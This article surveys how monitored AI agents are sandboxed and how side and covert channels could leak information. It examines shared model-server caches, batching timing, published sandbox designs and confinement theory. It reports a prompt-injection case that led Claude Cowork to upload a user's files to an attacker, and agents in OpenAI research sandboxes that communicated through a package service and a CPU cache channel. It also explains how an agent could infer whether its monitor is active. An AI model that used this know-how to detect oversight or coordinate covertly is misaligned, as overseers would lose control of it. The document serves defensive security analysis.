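# Side channels and the isolation of monitored AI agents

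## Isolation, side channels and shared AI servers

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, rather than only replying in text. Companies that run agents restrain them mainly by confining their code to a sandbox, which is a restricted computing environment, and by assigning a monitor. The monitor is a person, program or model that watches the agent's actions and can flag or stop them. OpenAI's November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists sandboxing and monitoring as separate layers of protection. Both rely on the assumption that the agent can learn and send out only what its permitted interfaces allow.

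Security researchers have long had reason to doubt such assumptions. Programs that share a machine affect one another's speed, and anyone able to measure that speed can sometimes work out what a neighbouring program was doing. Agents often share machines with their monitors and with other customers' programs. How much this matters depends first on where an agent runs.

### Where an agent runs

An agent runs in two places. It acts in the sandbox, on a host computer, but its text comes from a model server, a machine with powerful chips that runs the language model for many requests at once. An ordinary program called the harness carries messages between the two.

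*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs through. The harness builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to a remote server. The model there returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. The commands run on the user's machine, while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. The sandbox covers only the command shell that Codex provides, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

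The two places were not always so distinct. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineers explain that they first put the harness, the session's records and the agent's working files in one container. Code written by the model then ran alongside the session's passwords and access tokens, so an attacker who planted an instruction in something the agent read only had to get the model to look for them there. The engineers moved the harness out of the container and kept the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Claude can now start reasoning before any container exists. Such an agent therefore runs for part of the time on the model server alone, without a sandbox.

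Three kinds of sandbox are common. A container is one or more processes that the operating system isolates from other processes, although they all share the same kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one physical machine can run several. A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own kernel but omits most of the simulated hardware so that it starts quickly, in about 125 milliseconds according to *Firecracker Sandbox*, part of the documentation for Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for running agents.

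Containers isolate less strongly than virtual machines because they share a kernel. Vercel's *microVM vs container* points out that a flaw in a shared kernel can undermine the isolation between all the containers that depend on it. Putting several containers inside one virtual machine does not help, since they then share that machine's kernel. Unikraft's *The mighty microVM*, a vendor's page, rates virtual machines as the strongest isolation commonly available on the market. Even so, two virtual machines may share a physical processor, and no sandbox affects the model server, which runs elsewhere and handles the agent's prompts alongside those of other users.

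Some monitors depend on model servers, just as the agents they watch do. The simplest monitor is a person who approves each command before it runs, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that replaces that person in the company's coding agent. The classifier reviews each tool call, lets safe ones run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In the company's own test, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The classifier is itself a language model, and it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the feature came out, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety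 and speed*.

According to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI's engineers, OpenAI's classifiers for dangerous content start at the same moment as the model's own computation. They finish during the wait before the first word of the answer, and most users never notice them.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as response time, that reveals something about another party's activity. For example, a neighbour who sees the upstairs family's electricity meter barely move for two weeks can guess that they have gone away.

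A covert channel is an unintended path that two cooperating parties use to pass information they are forbidden to exchange. For example, two pupils might agree before an exam that one cough means "true" and two coughs mean "false".

The difference between a side channel and a covert channel is whether the sender cooperates. The family upstairs does not want to inform the neighbour, while the coughing pupil does want to inform a friend. The same physical effect can serve either purpose, since the family could also arrange with an accomplice to leave a heater on as a signal. The *covert channel* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the transfer breaks the system's security policy but "does not exceed the entities' access authorizations". Each pupil does only what the rules of the room permit, so a check of permissions will not find the channel.

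A side channel might give an agent a hint of what its monitor is doing, and a covert channel might let two agents exchange messages when their operator believes they have no contact. Computer scientists have studied how to prevent such leaks since Butler Lampson posed the confinement problem in 1973. The strictest standard they use is noninterference, which requires that nothing one party does affect what another observes. The hallway meter fails this standard, as does nearly any machine that two parties share to save money.

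### How a model server reads a prompt

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The server first processes the whole prompt in one pass, a stage called prefill. It then produces the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode.

During prefill, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. The model uses the key to compute how relevant that token is to a later one, and the value carries what the token contributes if it is relevant. To generate each new token of the answer, the model needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The server stores them in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time.

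The same store can also be reused across requests. The keys and values of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have the same keys and values up to the first token that differs. A server that keeps these results after a request has finished can avoid recomputing them when a later prompt begins the same way. The kept results form a prefix cache, and a request is a cache hit when the beginning of its prompt is already in the cache.

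Most servers do this block by block. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens, as *Fairway* (2026) describes. It labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* illustrates this with the sentence "A gentle breeze stirred the leaves as children laughed in the distance", split into three blocks of four words. Another request can reuse the block "laughed in the distance" only if the same eight words come before it. A request that differs only in the last word can still reuse the first two blocks, but one that differs in the first word can't reuse any of them.

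The server reuses only full blocks. In a second example from the same document, each block holds four tokens, and a new prompt of 14 tokens matches an older one for its first 10, so the server reuses 8. When memory runs short, vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest. A hit therefore shows that some request contained this opening and that the server handled it recently enough for the blocks to still be in memory.

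If the first 1,500 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt are in the cache, the server fetches their keys and values and computes only the other 500 before it starts to answer. (If the cache stores tokens in blocks of 16, only 93 full blocks match, or 1,488 tokens, which leaves 512 to compute.) The server does about a quarter of the prefill work, so the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer, shrinks accordingly.

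Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed the effect on one Nvidia A100 chip with a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first piece of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it, a saving of about 0.055 milliseconds per token. On the same machine, the 1,488 reused tokens in the example would save roughly 80 milliseconds, which a program with a clock could measure even though a person would barely notice it.

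Reusing a cached prefix does not change what the model writes, so engineers see little downside to prefix caching, and a reviewer who reads only the answers cannot detect it. The obvious sign is a faster response, but there can be others. OpenAI tells customers how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, because it charges less for them, so a customer can detect a cache hit without timing anything. For example, a usage record in OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the feature shows 2,006 prompt tokens, 1,920 of them cached.

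### Why operators share caches and batch requests

Providers reuse computation to cut costs, and they pass part of the saving on to customers. Reuse can make prefill several times faster, according to *WavePP* (2026). For OpenAI's newer models, storing an opening for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input rate, according to the company's current guide to prompt caching. Reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary rate or, on several of the latest models, a twentieth. At a tenth, using the same opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once at the ordinary rate, compared with 10 times as much without caching.

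Agents gain more from caching than most users do, because each prompt in the loop begins with the whole previous prompt. Bolin writes that the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation with cache hits, and with the square of the length without them. OpenAI's guide mentions one agent deployment in which more than 90 percent of input tokens came from the cache. It also describes a judge, a model that grades finished conversations against a fixed rubric, for which the rate was about 70 percent. A monitor's prompt is structured like the judge's, with long, fixed instructions first and the new behaviour to assess at the end, so it is very well suited to caching.

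Some of the reuse is between users, since many requests open with the same instructions or document. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of up to 30 percent for this reuse, based on real prompt collections. An operator who gives each user a separate cache loses this reuse.

Batching works similarly. While generating an answer, a model server spends most of its time reading the model's weights and the stored keys and values from memory. If it processes many requests in the same step, it reads the weights only once for all of them, so each chip produces more answers. But the requests then wait on one another, and a long prompt from one customer can delay the rest. Response time therefore depends on other customers' activity, even when their prompts share no text.

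Batching also makes cache hits harder to detect from timing. Pennas and colleagues found that the timing gap between hits and misses widens with longer shared openings and larger models, narrows on faster chips, and nearly disappears when the server is busy, because queueing then accounts for most of the delay. An observer who guesses from timing will therefore make mistakes. Such guesses can be scored by their advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when a text is cached, minus that probability when it is not. The advantage is 0 if timing leaks nothing and 1 if the observer is always right. Someone who says "cached" for 90 of 100 cached texts and for 20 of 100 others has an advantage of 0.7.

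Operators choose how widely a cache is shared. Customers or accounts served by the same machines are tenants of those machines, and a group of users or processes that may learn about each other's activity is a trust domain. A cache that spans more than one trust domain can reveal activity in one to users or processes in another. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) explains that a local cache serves only the requests that reach one server process, whereas a shared store lets many servers reuse each other's results and keeps them after any one server has shut down. Operators can also divide a cache by adding a value called a salt to the cache keys, so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. The salt is optional in vLLM.

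OpenAI does not share caches between organisations. Within an organisation, the customer decides whether to divide the cache, and can do so by giving each user a separate key. OpenAI's guide recommends this partly to prevent users from probing for one another's cached text. An agent and its monitor may well belong to the same organisation, in which case the separation between organisations does not isolate them from each other.

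### Three questions for the evidence

None of this yet shows that an agent could learn anything. The attacker whom Pennas and colleagues and Addagada have in mind is an ordinary customer who sends requests to a model server and times the replies. An agent usually stands somewhere else. It receives the text that its harness passes on, together with whatever its code can observe inside the sandbox, and the time to first token appears in neither unless the operator lets it through. A leak that a customer can measure may be out of an agent's reach, and an agent whose sandbox shares a processor with other programs may be exposed to signals that no customer of the model server would see. The evidence has to answer three questions about an agent in that position:

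1. What could it learn about other users, such as the text of their prompts or the fact that they were active?
2. What could it learn about its monitor, such as the instructions the monitor works from or whether it is running at a given moment?
3. What could it learn about how it is overseen, such as which actions get a review, how often, and how soon afterwards?

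## What published sandbox designs take for granted

A design document shows which paths between an agent and the outside world its designers considered and which they assumed they could ignore. It is weak evidence about whether a sandbox leaks, because designers can state an assumption without testing it, but it identifies what needs testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

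Public documents are also incomplete. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in detail, so it may have safeguards for shared processors or model servers that it doesn't mention, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has complained that sandboxing products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

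### Which paths lead outside

The basic assumption is clearest in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a research design that places a monitor at the boundary of the microVM in which the agent runs. The agent's file changes go to a temporary copy and its network requests go through a proxy, and the monitor decides which of them take effect. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all reach the boundary as the same file and network operations, so the agent can't avoid the monitor by doing the same thing in a different way.

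The monitor can release an action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent carries on. Suppose an attacker's setup guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Legitimate projects do this too, so the monitor holds the change. When the script later runs and tries to send a private key to an outside address, the monitor refuses, and a reviewer (by default a language model) discards the script.

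The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents against attacks that hide instructions in what they read. On this benchmark, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. Agents completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks with Kairos, compared with 82.7 percent without it. A strict version that refused everything its written policy did not allow completed only 42.7 percent.

Those figures concern agents that an outsider has misled. For an agent that is itself hostile, Hempel and colleagues offer a narrower guarantee, which they call confinement: every effect that leaves the sandbox passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refused. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

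- The channels that the monitor controls are the only channels to the outside.
- The link to the model provider counts as internal, and the provider does not collude with the attacker.
- The host computer and the monitor are trustworthy and work correctly.

Hempel and colleagues also exclude covert channels and escapes from the isolation layer from their scope. A covert channel on a machine running Kairos would therefore not refute their argument, but it would make the first assumption false for that machine.

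The paper's formal model has no place for timing either. It represents each event at the boundary as

e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

where ch is the channel (file, network or control), dir the direction, op the operation, obj the file or address concerned, and v the content. The monitor sees these events in order, but the record of an event does not include how long anything took. All three guarantees, moreover, concern effects that go out. A side channel brings information in. A program that notices its own calculation running slower than usual has sent nothing, so there is no event for the monitor to examine.

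Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced sandboxing in Claude Code, explains that effective sandboxing requires both file and network isolation, because a compromised agent could exploit the lack of either one. This makes both necessary, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that the two together are enough.

The assumption about the model provider has already caused trouble, though through a permitted connection and not a side channel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a flaw that outsiders reported in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions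 and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the uploads because it checked only their destination.

The attacker only had to be another customer of the same provider, with no collusion by Anthropic. A design that treats the link to the provider as internal therefore needs another way to limit what travels over it. Anthropic's engineers added a proxy that accepts only the token issued to the agent's virtual machine. They now think of approving an address as permitting every function the agent can reach through it.

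### Sharing a host

Some designs do include covert channels among the threats. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tencent, propose an operating system in which agents never handle files or network connections directly. Before it starts, an agent submits a manifest that declares the data, tools and destinations it needs. The system then builds only the interfaces listed in the manifest, so an agent that has not declared network access has no network functions in its environment.

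The design's threat model covers an attacker who passes information through the frequency of calls, the size of outputs, timing, or the presence of an interface. The proposed kernel gives each agent processor time in predetermined slices, which makes it harder to send signals by competing for the processor. A gateway handles everything the agent sends out, padding messages to disguise their size and controlling how quickly they leave.

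The aim is to shrink these channels, which a gateway can do by limiting the length and frequency of messages. Suppose an agent sends one message a second and can choose among 1,024 lengths. Each choice carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so the lengths alone could carry 36,000 bits an hour, or about 4,500 characters of plain text. If the gateway permits only four lengths and one message a minute, each message carries 2 bits and the total falls to 120 bits an hour, or 15 characters. That is 300 times less, but still enough for a password. To close the channel, the gateway would have to send messages of one length on a fixed schedule, including empty ones when the agent had nothing to report.

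Zhao and colleagues assume that the hardware's isolation of memory and virtual machines is "logically reliable". A processor can meet that condition by never letting one program read another's data, yet still leak information through timing. Predetermined time slices hide a neighbouring program's demand for processor time, but they do not by themselves clear what that program left in the processor's caches. The paper presents an architecture but leaves open how to build the agent's environment, so someone would have to build a working version and measure how much the side channels shrink.

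Both research designs focus mainly on attackers who want to send something out of the sandbox or change something outside it. Neither threat model lists an agent that watches a shared machine to learn about its neighbours or its monitor.

The companies' documents are less explicit about their assumptions, but they describe systems in use. Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main agent products, and the neighbours differ accordingly:

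- On claude.ai, code runs on Anthropic's side in a container that uses gVisor, software that puts a second, smaller kernel between the program and the host's own. The files last only for the session.
- Claude Code runs on the user's machine, in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. By default, the agent may read files, write only inside its workspace, and not use the network.
- Claude Cowork also runs on the user's machine, but executes code in a full virtual machine.

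In the second and third cases, the programs that share the processor with the agent usually belong to the user. They could belong to other customers only on claude.ai, where Anthropic says its aims include protecting "each tenant from one another". The code there runs on what the company calls "isolated infrastructure", a phrase that leaves open whether two customers' containers can share a physical processor. Anthropic does not discuss side channels in this account.

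Anthropic reports that gVisor and the virtual machine software have been dependable, while a network proxy that its own engineers wrote failed. This is useful evidence about break-ins, which cross a boundary and may leave traces, but much weaker evidence about side channels, because an observer who only measures delays breaks no rule and may leave nothing in the logs.

OpenAI's documents show its attention moving from shared software to shared hardware. In its August 2026 report on a July security incident, OpenAI describes its research sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". In most training and evaluation settings, the agents in them were "meant to remain isolated from one another". But some sandboxes could reach a package service, where OpenAI hosted installable software internally, and agents began using it as a message board.

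OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company has since reconfigured its research environment to remove "potentially vulnerable shared services". It also requires stronger sandboxes for work that runs untrusted code, including software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. The document covers shared services and networks but does not mention shared processors or timing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an October account of its offline training environment, lists communication across isolated tasks among the findings of agents assigned to attack the company's defences. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* attributes that communication to a shared processor.

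### Sharing a model server

The published designs do less to protect the model server, the other place where an agent runs. Hempel and colleagues note that an operator could drop their assumption about the provider by running the model inside the isolated environment. That would also remove the other users of the model server. However, they made the assumption so that Kairos could work with frontier models, the most capable available, many of which run only on their developers' servers.

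The reviewer in Kairos is also a language model by default, so an operator could easily have the agent and its reviewer send prompts to the same provider. Hempel and colleagues consider that hidden instructions might mislead the reviewer, and they limit its authority to actions that the policy has held back. Their assumptions set aside what the agent might infer from sharing a server with the reviewer. The agent also learns something about its oversight openly, because the monitor notifies it when refusing an action.

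In AgenticOS, the manifest lists which model sessions an agent may use and how much computation it may use on them, so the system rations the model as it does other services. None of the five threats that Zhao and colleagues list concerns the model service's other customers.

Anthropic's containment account discusses the model's behaviour at some length. It describes instructions, classifiers and training that make harmful actions less likely, and stresses that such measures can never be completely effective. It does not discuss the sharing of the servers that run Claude, though here too Anthropic may have safeguards that the document does not describe.

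At OpenAI, much of the oversight takes place on the model servers. In the monitoring system the company described in August, small classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates, so they have to run alongside the model. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computation it was monitoring, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning.

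OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload in which a model generates output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), this works whether or not a researcher's own program includes a stop function. The report attributes the delay to a cache that stores the results of permission checks.

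This arrangement lets OpenAI see everything its research models generate, even if a sandbox fails. It also places monitors and agents close together. In the August document, OpenAI does not say whether an agent could notice from its own response times that a more compute-intensive investigation had begun, or whether the investigators' prompts share a cache with the agent's. The answers depend on how the company has divided its servers and on what timing information the harness passes to the agent.

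### One barrier or several

Trail of Bits, a security firm, argued in August 2026 that a virtual machine alone is no longer enough to contain a capable agent. Designers of layered sandboxes agree and keep the virtual machine as one barrier among several. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November document describes three barriers for research: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

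Adding layers makes a sandbox much harder to escape if the layers fail independently. An attacker who gets through each of two unrelated barriers in 1 attempt out of 100 would get through both in about 1 attempt out of 10,000. OpenAI's August requirements reflect this reasoning, since compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in Claude Cowork, where two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full control inside the machine.

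The calculation fails for leaks through shared hardware, because a container and a virtual machine on the same processor are not independent barriers. A difference in timing can pass through both without breaking either. The network boundary still helps by limiting who can receive the information. Two offline sandboxes that signal to each other through a shared host still cannot reach anyone outside the cluster. This helps protect against data theft, but it does little if the sandboxes were meant to keep the two agents from coordinating.

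Stronger isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, and concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

How much a developer relies on the sandbox depends on the stage of a model's life. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. Leaks between sandboxes therefore matter most during research, while leaks between customers of a model server become a concern after public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)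 notes that the company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

### Assumptions and the evidence that could test them

The assumptions below have to be tested in different ways. An experiment on a single machine can disprove the claim that no other channel exists, but experiments cannot prove it. Checking how a particular provider has set up its servers requires an audit of that provider, since a laboratory copy may have different settings.

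| Assumption | Who states it or relies on it | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitored channels are the only paths to the outside | Hempel and colleagues state it | Theory on what a shared machine can rule out; experiments on shared processors |
| The link to the model provider can count as internal | Hempel and colleagues state it | Audits of commercial AI services; incident reports |
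| The host and the monitor are trustworthy and work correctly | Hempel and colleagues state it | Code audits; attacks by test teams; incident reports |
| Hardware isolation between agents is logically reliable | Zhao and colleagues state it | Experiments on processors and graphics chips |
| Scheduling, padding and pacing shrink covert channels | Zhao and colleagues state it as a design aim | Measurements of what still gets through, and at what cost |
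| Containers on isolated infrastructure protect customers from one another | Anthropic relies on it for claude.ai | Experiments with two customers on one host; outside audits |
| One compromised workload or service cannot open a path to the internet | OpenAI states it as a design aim | Attacks by test teams; incident reports |
| An agent learns nothing about its monitor from a model server they share | Implicit in any design that ignores such leaks while both use one server | Experiments on shared caches and batching; audits of how providers divide them |

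## What theory says about sealing a shared system

Kairos depends on the claim that the monitored channels are the agent's only channels to the outside. That claim covers everything the machine does, including effects its designers never considered. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) examines what it would take to make such a claim true.

### The customer, the service and the bill

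In Lampson's example, a customer gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. The service processes the data and issues a bill. The owner must receive a copy of the bill without learning the data. Lampson asks how the customer can stop the service from leaking the data, even if it was written to do so. If the service does its job badly, the customer can see the wrong answers and complain, but a leak generally leaves no trace.

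Lampson then lists the leaks he can think of. The service might remember the data until its owner calls, write it to a file, send it in a message, or encode some of it in the amount of the bill. It might open and close a file that another program keeps trying to open, so that "locked" stands for one and "free" for zero. Or it might vary how hard it works the machine, and another program could notice the change in speed. Lampson reserves "covert" for paths like the last, which nobody intended to carry information at all. Later usage is broader and generally includes the locked file.

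Noise doesn't stop a program from sending messages by changing a shared machine's speed. Lampson points out that sender and receiver can choose an encoding that gets a message through reliably as long as the effect on speed isn't zero, though a weaker effect makes the message slower.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would certainly work, but Lampson rejects this rule as impractical because even the operating system's routine sharing of processor time counts as a call. He therefore lets the program call a supervisor that the customer trusts. The customer must decide what the service puts into every remaining channel, and the supervisor must make the service comply. For example, the customer works out the bill from a published tariff, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. To control the load on the machine, the supervisor might slow the program down or generate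 pointless disk activity. A gateway that sends uniform messages on a fixed schedule applies the same idea.

The supervisor's designers have to find every channel before they can block them all, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this for a system "of even moderate complexity". Blocking the channels may also require too many resources. In that case, he suggested limiting how much information they can carry instead, if the customer is willing to accept some leakage.

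His rules also assume that the confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next. This nearly holds when the operator wipes the sandbox after every session, but not when the agent keeps notes between sessions.

### Noninterference and capacity

*Security Policies and Security Models*, by Goguen and Meseguer (1982), defined a system without leaks in terms of a property that one can prove or refute. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the idea became a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of classified data.

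In the notation of Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, let w be the sequence of everyone's inputs, and let Y(w) be what user Y sees at the end of it. Let w/X be the same sequence with user X's inputs deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every possible w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

The definition compares two histories, one in which X acted and one in which X did nothing, and requires Y to see the same thing in both. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a set of commands that can create, change or delete a file but do not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, it must always appear to that user not to exist, whatever anyone does with those commands.

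A proof of noninterference covers only what Y can see in the model. Goguen and Meseguer's examples of output are screen displays and printed listings. If the model leaves out when each output arrives, as the formal model behind Kairos does, a system can satisfy the equation and still leak information through delays.

Noninterference gives a yes or no, whereas channel capacity measures how much gets through. Millen treats the machine as a communication line from X to Y and borrows his measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about what Y will see, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows what X did. The difference is the information that X's behaviour conveys:

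I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The capacity is the largest I(X;Y) that X can achieve by choosing how often to send each input. Millen proved that noninterference makes I(X;Y) zero if X acts independently of the other users. He also used a very small machine to show that I(X;Y) can be zero without noninterference.

The machine is a single switch, initially off. Users X, Y and Z can each flip it, and Y can look at it. X plainly interferes with Y, because one flip by X changes what Y sees. But suppose Y knows nothing about Z's flips, and Z is as likely to make an even number of them as an odd number. The switch is then on half the time whatever X does, and Y learns nothing about X. If q is the probability that the users other than X make an even number of flips, the capacity in bits per look is

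C = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q)

The capacity is 0 bits at q = 0.5, about 0.53 bits at q = 0.9, and 1 bit at q = 1, when Y can predict the others perfectly.

Noninterference is therefore a pessimistic standard, since it assumes that an observer may know or control what everyone else does. On a shared model server, the other customers are in Z's position. Their traffic obscures cache hits, as Pennas and colleagues found on busy servers, but it gives less protection when the server is quiet. A channel capacity measured during busy hours may be far too low for quiet ones.

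### Slow leaks and short secrets

Designers who accept some leakage need to decide how much. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, classed channels above 100 bits per second as "high" because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also said administrators should be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

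A channel at that last threshold carries 0.1 bit per second. Over eight hours, that adds up to 2,880 bits, or 360 characters of plain text. The leak is negligible for the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, because sending those 112 billion bits would take about 35,000 years. But it would be disastrous for a 256-bit encryption key, which would take 43 minutes to send.

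In *Covert Channels*, written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) showed that capacity can be even more misleading. They describe a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes one clock tick and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as the message grows. Capacity measures the rate for long messages, so this channel's capacity is zero, yet it can deliver a short secret of four bits without error in 15 ticks.

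Moskowitz and Kang proposed a supplementary test, the small message criterion. A designer specifies the shortest message that matters, how quickly it would have to get out, and how accurately it would have to arrive, and then checks the channel against all three.

Moskowitz and Kang also worked out how much adding noise slows a system. In their example, a database accepts a low-level user's update only if every higher-level user agrees, so a high-level user could signal to the low-level one by agreeing or refusing. The system can obscure the signal by making users refuse at random. With 13 other users who each refuse a tenth of the time, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt, down from 1. But when nobody is signalling and all 15 users refuse at that rate, an update needs almost five attempts on average. They concluded that practical systems of this kind can never eliminate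 covert channels entirely, because reliable software needs acknowledgements and an acknowledgement can carry a signal.

### When the sender can choose what to leak

Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) defined an AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He hoped it would delay harm from a superintelligent system while people still benefited from it. Slides by Babcock credit the paper with the strictest possible policy, asking the system only a few multiple-choice questions. Ten questions with four options each would let out 20 bits, too few to hide an elaborate message or trick.

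That policy counts bits, but Schroeder de Witt argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (June 2026) that this may not limit the damage. He returns to Lampson's customer and supposes that she can no longer compute the bill herself and can only check that it looks plausible. She is still guaranteed that the owner can learn at most the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt accepts this bound on leakage but denies that it is also a bound on harm.

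He supposes that the service and its owner are both learned agents that can reason and share much knowledge about the world. Each can work out, without discussion, which fact about the customer would hurt her most if it got out, for instance that she is likely to default on a loan. Since both already know what the message will be about, the bill has to carry only the answer, and a yes or no takes one bit. Narrowing the channel from 1,000 bits to 10 therefore removes 99 percent of the possible leakage but may not reduce the harm at all.

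Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is partly compression, because shared knowledge acts as a codebook that the agents never have to transmit. The bound on leakage still holds, because classical theory already allows for any code. His concern is how the sender decides what to send with its few bits.

A different objection is harder to dismiss. Schroeder de Witt holds that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record. But a programmer could have written Lampson's service to leak exactly the credit score. Moskowitz and Kang were already worried about short, sensitive messages in 1994, and an established literature measures leakage by its value to an adversary. With learned agents, though, nobody has to choose the damaging fact in advance. An agent can read data that its makers never saw, judge what matters most in it, and expect its partner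 to reach the same judgement.

How often two agents would reach the same judgement is an empirical question, and the note reports no experiment of its own. It cites studies in which language models settled on common conventions in coordination games, and preliminary work, some of it unpublished, suggesting that success depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge.

Schroeder de Witt does not reject the classical reasoning altogether. He says that a limit on leaked information supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

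- The sender is not strategic, so it does not pick out the most damaging fact.
- The two parties share too little knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

When harm is spread over many bits, the last condition is often easy to meet. Suppose a database holds one million customer records of 1,000 bits each, all equally sensitive. The channel that carries 2,880 bits in a working day could transmit fewer than three of them. A strategic sender gains nothing by choosing among equally sensitive records, so the limit on bits also limits the harm. Model weights are similar, because 2,880 bits out of 112 billion are useless to a thief. But if one of the million records belongs to a head of government, the sender can choose that one, and the average harm per record is of little use to the designer.

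The condition is very hard to meet for a single yes-or-no fact. A medical diagnosis shared by one person in a thousand has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so the channel would have to carry less than that in total.

Even this may be too weak as stated. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. A channel that conveys half a bit about it meets the condition, yet the receiver could guess correctly 89 percent of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt gives a stricter and safer requirement, that the channel should carry "almost no information" about the damaging fact.

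Much of what an agent might learn about its oversight is equally brief, such as the yes-or-no answer to whether a monitor is running or whether anyone reviewed the last action. If a side channel reveals the monitor, no sender has to be strategic and no two parties have to agree on anything, because the observer alone chooses what to look for. The first two conditions then give no protection, and only a very small leak is acceptable.

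Schroeder de Witt advises limiting what agents could jointly accomplish even if a signal gets through. He also predicts that more capable monitors will not restore the link between leakage and harm, because monitors mainly improve at finding and shrinking channels while agents improve at using whatever remains. He supports this prediction by argument rather than measurement, and a monitor that recognised coordinated behaviour early enough to stop it would be evidence against the prediction.

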